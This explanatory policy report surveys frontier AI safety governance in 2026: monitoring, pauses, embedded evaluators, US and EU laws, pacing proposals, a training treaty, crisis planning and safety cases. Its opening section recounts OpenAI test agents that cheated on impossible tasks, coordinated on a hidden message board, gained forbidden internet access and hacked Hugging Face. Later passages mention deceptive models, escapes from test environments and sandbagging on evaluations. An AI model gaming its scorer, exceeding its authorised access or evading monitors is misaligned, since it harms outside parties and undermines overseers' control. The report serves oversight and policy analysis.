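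Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, mostly meant to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the non-profit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

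Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and began looking for a way to cheat. They soon found one, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company without permission, and a few refused to take part.

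OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have limited the damage, but it had not applied them to these tests. When it later gave the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model tried to compromise computer infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors available in July would have worked, because OpenAI had studied the incident by then.

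People missed warnings as well. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know what the messages meant, and hacking tests resumed after the repairs. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to the attack the next day.

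The explanation of what was missing comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the outside investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. But OpenAI had little reason to invent failures of its own, and its formal rules had the same gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covered models released to the public but only some internal uses.

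OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all tool use. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

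OpenAI also now trains agents by rewarding them for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and continually has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems so that engineers can find weaknesses.

### Internal and public release

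OpenAI takes a model through research, internal deployment and public release, with a safety review before each move. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Isolation helps little at this stage, so the company relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

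In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR did not expect Anthropic's method to detect a high risk reliably. After seeing unpublished examples, METR judged the monitoring weaker than public information suggested. If METR is right, the same safeguards could become inadequate for a more capable model without any visible failure beforehand.

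Public release also exposes a model to users who deliberately try to cause harm, so OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Outside testing can also create risks. A model that Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

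In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release because of a test result, although it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

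Many employees doubt that reviews of this kind will be enough. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not say how many employees shared these views, so its report is better evidence of serious concern than of how dangerous the models are.

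Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from some misuse, but Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July incident supports this, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

### The power to halt

OpenAI has paused some of its frontier work twice. The first pause, announced on 18 August, stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the company's latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened security and expanded monitoring. The second, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

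The second pause began after an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was of that kind, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

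In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. Staff no longer depend on each researcher having written a stop function into their own program. However, the system shortens only the delay after someone decides to act, so it reduces the total delay very little if staff take two hours to decide.

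A company can respond to alerts faster by letting the staff on duty stop a job without asking permission. This will cause some unnecessary stops. Suppose each stop costs $100,000 in lost computing time, and one alert in 200 is a real escape that would cause $50 million in damage. Stopping after every alert would then prevent an average of $250,000 in damage per alert, more than the stop costs. OpenAI aims to eventually have severe alerts trigger a shutdown automatically.

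### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot easily check these measures because much of the evidence is secret. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company. He compared them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. Banks understand their risks better than outsiders do, so an examiner working on site may notice a dangerous practice before it harms the public.

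In October, six METR employees received equipment, desks and access to Anthropic's internal systems. They can see roughly what the company's own risk-assessment team sees, except for information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. They can observe training and safeguards in operation, which testing a finished model would not allow. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

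METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR can then tell readers what access it had and whether the removals affected its findings, though readers still can't judge evidence they haven't seen. In November, METR used a similar right to disclose the redactions in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

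Taking money from the company being assessed can also limit an evaluator's independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies for these assessments, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the July investigation. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, but neither arrangement exists yet.

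Unpaid evaluators may still hold back because they depend on companies for access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. A reader who commented on the report objected to these terms and suggested legally requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, with access like that of US transport-accident investigators.

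Unlike METR, bank examiners have the legal power to demand documents, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Even these powers may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish a warning, but someone else has to act on it.

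### Whether voluntary measures survive competition

Critics expect companies to abandon safety measures when these become expensive. In an illustrative case, a safeguard costs a company $200 million in lost sales if it acts alone, but $50 million if its competitors adopt the safeguard too. The safeguard lowers the chance of a serious accident from 15% to 5%, and an accident would cost the company $1 billion. The safeguard therefore saves the company $100 million on average, which exceeds its cost only if competitors also adopt it. If the accident would also cost other people $5 billion, the safeguard saves them $500 million on average, but the company has no commercial reason to count that saving.

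The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern, since both companies loosened promises that could have left them behind less careful competitors. Measures that also protect the company are more likely to last. Monitoring can stop agents from damaging a developer's own computers, and securing model weights protects its most valuable property.

Amodei accepts that competition can weaken safety but argues that it can also improve safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is his own account of his company's influence, and an employer can copy a visible practice without accepting delays that hurt its business. OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence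 that a company will sometimes give something up for safety, although these all followed an embarrassing public failure.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives. In the example above, any arrangement that got competitors to adopt the safeguard would turn a $100 million loss into a $50 million gain. A voluntary agreement could do this only as long as every important competitor kept to it.

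## What governments can put in place now

Unlike a company, a government can require all competing developers to adopt a safety measure at the same time. Most laws so far make developers explain how they manage severe risks and report what goes wrong. Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a model they consider too dangerous. Amodei and others want Congress to give officials that power and to limit how fast AI may advance, but the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

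### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The details of these two laws in the table below come from SB 53's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, and from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The last row describes the EU's AI Act.

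| Law | Who has the full duties | What they must do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a risk summary with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
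| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, but report critical incidents within 72 hours and tell the state who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless they show the risk is absent | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

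Illinois's SB 315 also covers large frontier developers and will require them to have an independent audit every year from 2028. New York's final RAISE Act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also cut the fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

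The American fines are small for a large developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe California $1 million for a violation, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. The European Commission can also run its own tests on a model and order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. The power to order a withdrawal gives the Commission less influence over models that a company keeps for its own staff.

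SB 53 makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could still drop a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Incident reports may also miss important warnings. Under SB 53, an incident is critical if it causes death or injury in certain ways, if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably have qualified only if the agents' behaviour met the deception criterion. New York's definition is almost the same,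 so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. However, New York has created an office that can add reporting requirements, which could cover near misses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models agreed to set up:

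1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

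The accord has no penalties and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The company's own board is the final level of oversight, so directors could ignore an auditor's warning without violating any rule, although they would be breaking a promise.

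A company that signed could give its promise some legal force by writing the four layers into its Californian safety framework. The state could then fine the company for failing to maintain them, at least until it rewrote the framework.

### Amodei's five principles

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory federal testing, which Trump's executive order on AI did not require. Amodei's November essay expands this into five principles for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

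Three of the principles are about identifying the risks. Companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators embedded in the company would check its safeguards. The government could then block the model's release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

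Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can prevent disputes, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. But he prefers the government's judgment to that of companies assessing their own products.

The other two principles limit the speed of AI development. One would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The other is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, which an agency could lengthen. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

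Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If a law covered only significant improvements, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. For example, if the law counted a 20% rise in some capability score as significant, three successive models, each scoring 15% higher than the last, would raise the score by 52% in total without triggering the wait.

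Someone would also have to decide which research counts as safety research. Anthropic's 14-day trial wait lets safety and security staff use the new model immediately. This is sensible, but a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the next model both safer and more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the trial's short length to investor pressure to release new models.

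A weak federal law could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Amodei therefore wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that following them should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

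Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a strict federal law would need many Republican votes.

### Limits on computing power, models and risk

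The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed four other ways to slow American developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call these ideas tentative in *How to pace the US frontier*, having spent less than a week on them.

The simplest measure is a temporary halt to training. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers, leaving none for training. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap while officials prepare rules that let training resume.

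A milder rule would divide up each company's computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. This would discourage it from passing off capability research as safety research, because competitors could use whatever it published, so auditors would not have to judge whether each project was about safety. Officials would measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the shares.

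Alternatively, the government could require companies to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. This would slow research and delay the point at which the models doing it are capable enough to sabotage it or shape their successors to share their goals.

The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government might require, for example, an existential risk below 1% per month. That limit is permissive, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best system if officials run it well, but also the most vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

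| Proposal | What is measured | Who checks | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Whether a model is much more capable, and who uses it | A government agency and embedded evaluators | Many small improvements |
| Capability thresholds | Test results and safeguards | Government or licensed testers | Models that perform worse when they recognise a test |
| Shares of computing power | How the company uses its chips | Auditors with internal access | Disguising research as work for customers |
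| Minimum age of research models | When training ended, and what staff use the model for | Auditors with internal access | Improving an old model without counting it as new |
| Limit on risk | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Independent risk assessors | Choosing a lenient assessor |
| International limit on training | Operations per training run, and the location and use of chips | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Hidden chips or better training methods |

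Auditors can measure computing power far more reliably than they can estimate risk. But a company could obey a limit on computing power and still build something dangerous, for instance by using the 5% of computing power it had left to find a much better training method. A government that started with these limits would therefore still need people who could test models.

### An international limit on training

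A national law cannot bind foreign developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the computing power that makes a developer subject to SB 53. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that limit to train.

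Inspectors could enforce this because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to do some of this checking.

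The limit on chips would slow down a small hidden group of them. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. But 100 such groups working together could reach it in about a week if slow connections between the sites did not hold them back, so inspectors have to find small sites as well as large ones.

Better training methods are harder to police than hidden chips. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the slowest rate of improvement mentioned earlier, or in 13 months at the fastest. Developers could then build it without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more capable general AI. They think governments could monitor this research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands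 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

This is the most intrusive proposal considered here. It would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous still, mainly because people could lose control of it. On government abuse, they argue that private control of a superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence between countries.

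### Preparing for a crisis nobody has predicted

Even very reliable prevention can fail. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous incidents, and 100 begin in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks neglect what happens after prevention fails. A company that prepares for emergencies bears the whole cost, while the benefits are spread across society, so companies prepare too little.

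Governments appear poorly prepared as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Chinese and British researchers, assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August 2026. Most had institutions responsible for AI, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response and joint exercises across borders. Some governments may have secret plans that such a survey would miss, but companies and neighbouring countries can't coordinate with plans they don't know about.

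Planning for an AI emergency is hard because nobody knows what form it will take. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, instead of planning only for the most likely one.

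They built a wide range of scenarios from four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then checked actions a government might need to carry out, such as containing a model already in use, against each scenario. They asked whether the action would apply, whether officials could do it in time without special preparation, and whether something else could replace it. They also rated how effective the action would be and how much harm it might do to others.

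The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 actions, and none more than twice. In this small trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under almost every strategy a government might adopt. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 actions, with no substitutes, so missing one could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control. There are too few ratings to base a budget on, and the researchers say their ranking is tentative.

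A government can start using the method before anyone completes the ratings. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. Officials can work out now who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to make the company shut the computers down. Speed would matter, and OpenAI took about nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

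Mengesha also proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file their plans in advance. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. It might also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act. The registry's staff could then find gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to cut off a rogue model's access. Companies may resist, because a detailed plan limits their freedom to decide later.

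### Resilience or restriction

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Software companies and their customers can fix security flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. A fix helps only once people install it. If attackers need three days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 27 days. Installing it in ten days would cut the exposure to seven.

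Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This makes a biological weapon harder to build, with or without help from AI. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, or might split an order among several that do. Governments would therefore have to require screening and get suppliers to share warnings.

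In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should concentrate on such defences instead of restricting AI development, partly because better defences would be useful however fast AI advances. They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The persuasive email it is asked to write might be an advertisement or a scam, but an email provider can see that somebody has sent it to thousands of strangers. They expect restrictions on who can build powerful AI to become harder to enforce as the cost of building it falls, and to require increasingly intrusive surveillance. In their view, restrictions would also leave society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect a large share of users.

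Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not always be possible. Some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have capable AI before every hospital and power company has repaired its systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had prepared for. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be too dangerous to defend against, though they are judging inventions that don't exist.

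Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on misuse of existing models. No restriction on future training can recall an open-weight model, so society has to be able to withstand its misuse. Their approach offers much less protection against a highly capable system that escapes human control, because it could look for defences people had neglected. A government can also limit development and strengthen defences at the same time. If the limits delay dangerous models by four months, hospitals and power companies have four more months to repair their systems.

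### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that the companies an agency regulates have gained control of its rules, often to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before for supporting regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't, and its staff know more about the subject than most legislators.

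The record on SB 53 does not fit the accusation well. According to the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, but two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. Self-regulation can also serve the companies' interests. Under the White House accord, the companies will write the detailed standards themselves.

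A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier mainly delays the leading company, while competitors can catch up. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of the leader's advantage. The leader keeps more of its lead if every company has to wait after each of its own large improvements, because competitors that are catching up lose time too.

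Small companies have few duties under the state laws. Hardly any could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Those that train one but have less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about each model and report critical incidents to California, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York exempts academic research. These exemptions address most complaints about paperwork, but California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

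### Competition with China

A country that slows its companies may lose its lead. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a delay of about four months, which would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed.

Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may also steal American methods. Amodei wants to slow China further by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment, closing remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and stopping distillation.

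These measures might preserve enough of a lead to allow a delay of a few months, but not the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The US government can begin with a national law if it believes safety research needs only a little more time. If it expects the research to take many years, it needs an agreement with China, and a national law is useful mainly as practice and as evidence that the United States is serious.

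### Rules that go out of date

A fixed amount of computing power is a poor long-term measure of danger. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, a developer could then match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither state law would cover the new model. The largest companies will probably remain covered because they keep using more computing power, but others could build equally dangerous models a year or two later without being covered.

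Lawmakers can plan for this. SB 53 counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, towards the threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving work out of the initial training run. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. That is faster, but it lets officials weaken a rule with less public debate, so a legislature that delegates this power might require them to publish their evidence for each change.

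## What the claim that future AI is safe has to state

A law that lets officials block unsafe models works only if they can say what "safe" means. The statement "future AI is safe" is too vague to check, because it could refer to a chess program or a swarm of hacking agents, and to a risk of one death or of human extinction. To be checkable, it has to specify which systems it covers, who has them, what people use them for, over what period, and how much risk is acceptable.

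### The five parts of the claim

| Part | What the claim has to specify | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The model, its tools and its safeguards | Model M as released on 1 March 2027, with its filters and monitoring switched on |
| Hands | Who can use the model and who holds its weights | Anyone with an account; the weights stay on the developer's own computers |
| Uses | What people do with it, including foreseeable misuse | All uses, including deliberate attempts to cause harm |
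| Period | When the claim starts and stops applying | Twelve months from release |
| Risk tolerance | A harm, and the highest acceptable probability of it | Less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people |

Together, the answers make a checkable claim: "For twelve months from its release on 1 March 2027, Model M, with its safeguards on and its weights on the developer's computers, will have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, whatever its users try to do with it." "Causing" also needs a definition. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count a catastrophe as caused by AI if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems. This definition covers a terrorist who gets help from a model as well as a model that acts alone.

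Changing any one part of an AI system can change whether it is safe. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so showing that the model is safe with its safeguards does little to show that it is safe without them. If the developer releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards.

How a future system will be used is the hardest part of the claim to specify. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Other companies also adapt frontier models for purposes the original developer never considered, which makes it unclear whose risk assessment should cover the adapted model.

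The claim has to state the period it covers because a model can become more capable after its release, as users write better prompts and connect it to new software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the developer allows in advance for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to make its case again.

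Nobody can observe a probability of 1 in 100,000 directly, and a year without a disaster would barely test it. The claim can still be checked in a weaker sense, because critics can examine the reasons for it and everyone can agree on what would count as a failure.

A safety claim about future models is harder to state because nobody can describe a system that no one has trained yet. The claim has to be conditional, such as "no developer will release a model until it has shown that the model meets this tolerance". That is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave.

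### One model, one developer or all of AI

"This model is safe" is a claim about a single system, and tests of that system can support it. "This developer's models will be safe" also depends on whether the company will follow its own procedures when they become expensive. The company's safety framework and its record of changing that framework are both relevant evidence. "AI as a whole will be safe" covers every developer, including those that publish nothing and those that don't exist yet, as well as anyone who modifies an open-weight model. Good test results for one model are therefore very weak evidence that AI as a whole will be safe.

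Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the claims are. Imagine that ten developers each build five generations of frontier models, and that each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative. Each developer can truthfully say that its newest model is 99% likely not to cause one. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 50 models does is:

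1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Keeping the total risk under 1% would require every developer to keep the risk to about 0.02% per model, or one in 5,000. If nine did and the tenth stayed at 1% per model, the total would be about 6%, most of it from that one developer.

Developers use similar training methods and copy one another's safeguards, so the chances of failure are not independent. For a given risk per model, this lowers the total risk, because failures tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where the only danger is a single flaw that all 50 models either have or lack, the total risk is 1%.

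Shared causes also make a low total harder to reach. Suppose all ten developers reduce their risk to 0.02% per model, but every estimate assumes that the same monitoring method works. If the method has a 2% chance of failing, and failure would lead to a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3% instead of 1%. Further work on individual models could not bring it below 2%. The developers would have to test the method itself, or add another that fails for different reasons.

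### How a safety case works

Engineers in other dangerous industries support claims of this kind with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in other industries had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following fixed rules. After several accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to think through everything that could go wrong with their own systems. Safety cases then spread to oil platforms, transport and aerospace. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case set out in a standard type of diagram.

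Whoever reviews a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Clymer and colleagues adapt the method to AI. Combined with older practice, it runs roughly as follows:

1. State the top claim, including all five parts.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as "nobody steals the weights" or "the model does not help anyone make a biological weapon".
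3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that business customers will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as an agent and the classifier that watches it, and argue that none of them is likely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
5. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.
6. Attach evidence to each of the lowest-level claims, such as test results, security audits or expert reports.
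7. Record the known gaps, and name the person who accepts the risk that remains.

Unlike a collection of test results, a safety case includes an argument for why the results show that a system is safe. For example, a developer who cites a model's failure on a biology exam as evidence must also explain why a model that fails the exam could not help somebody make a weapon. A reviewer can then challenge that explanation.

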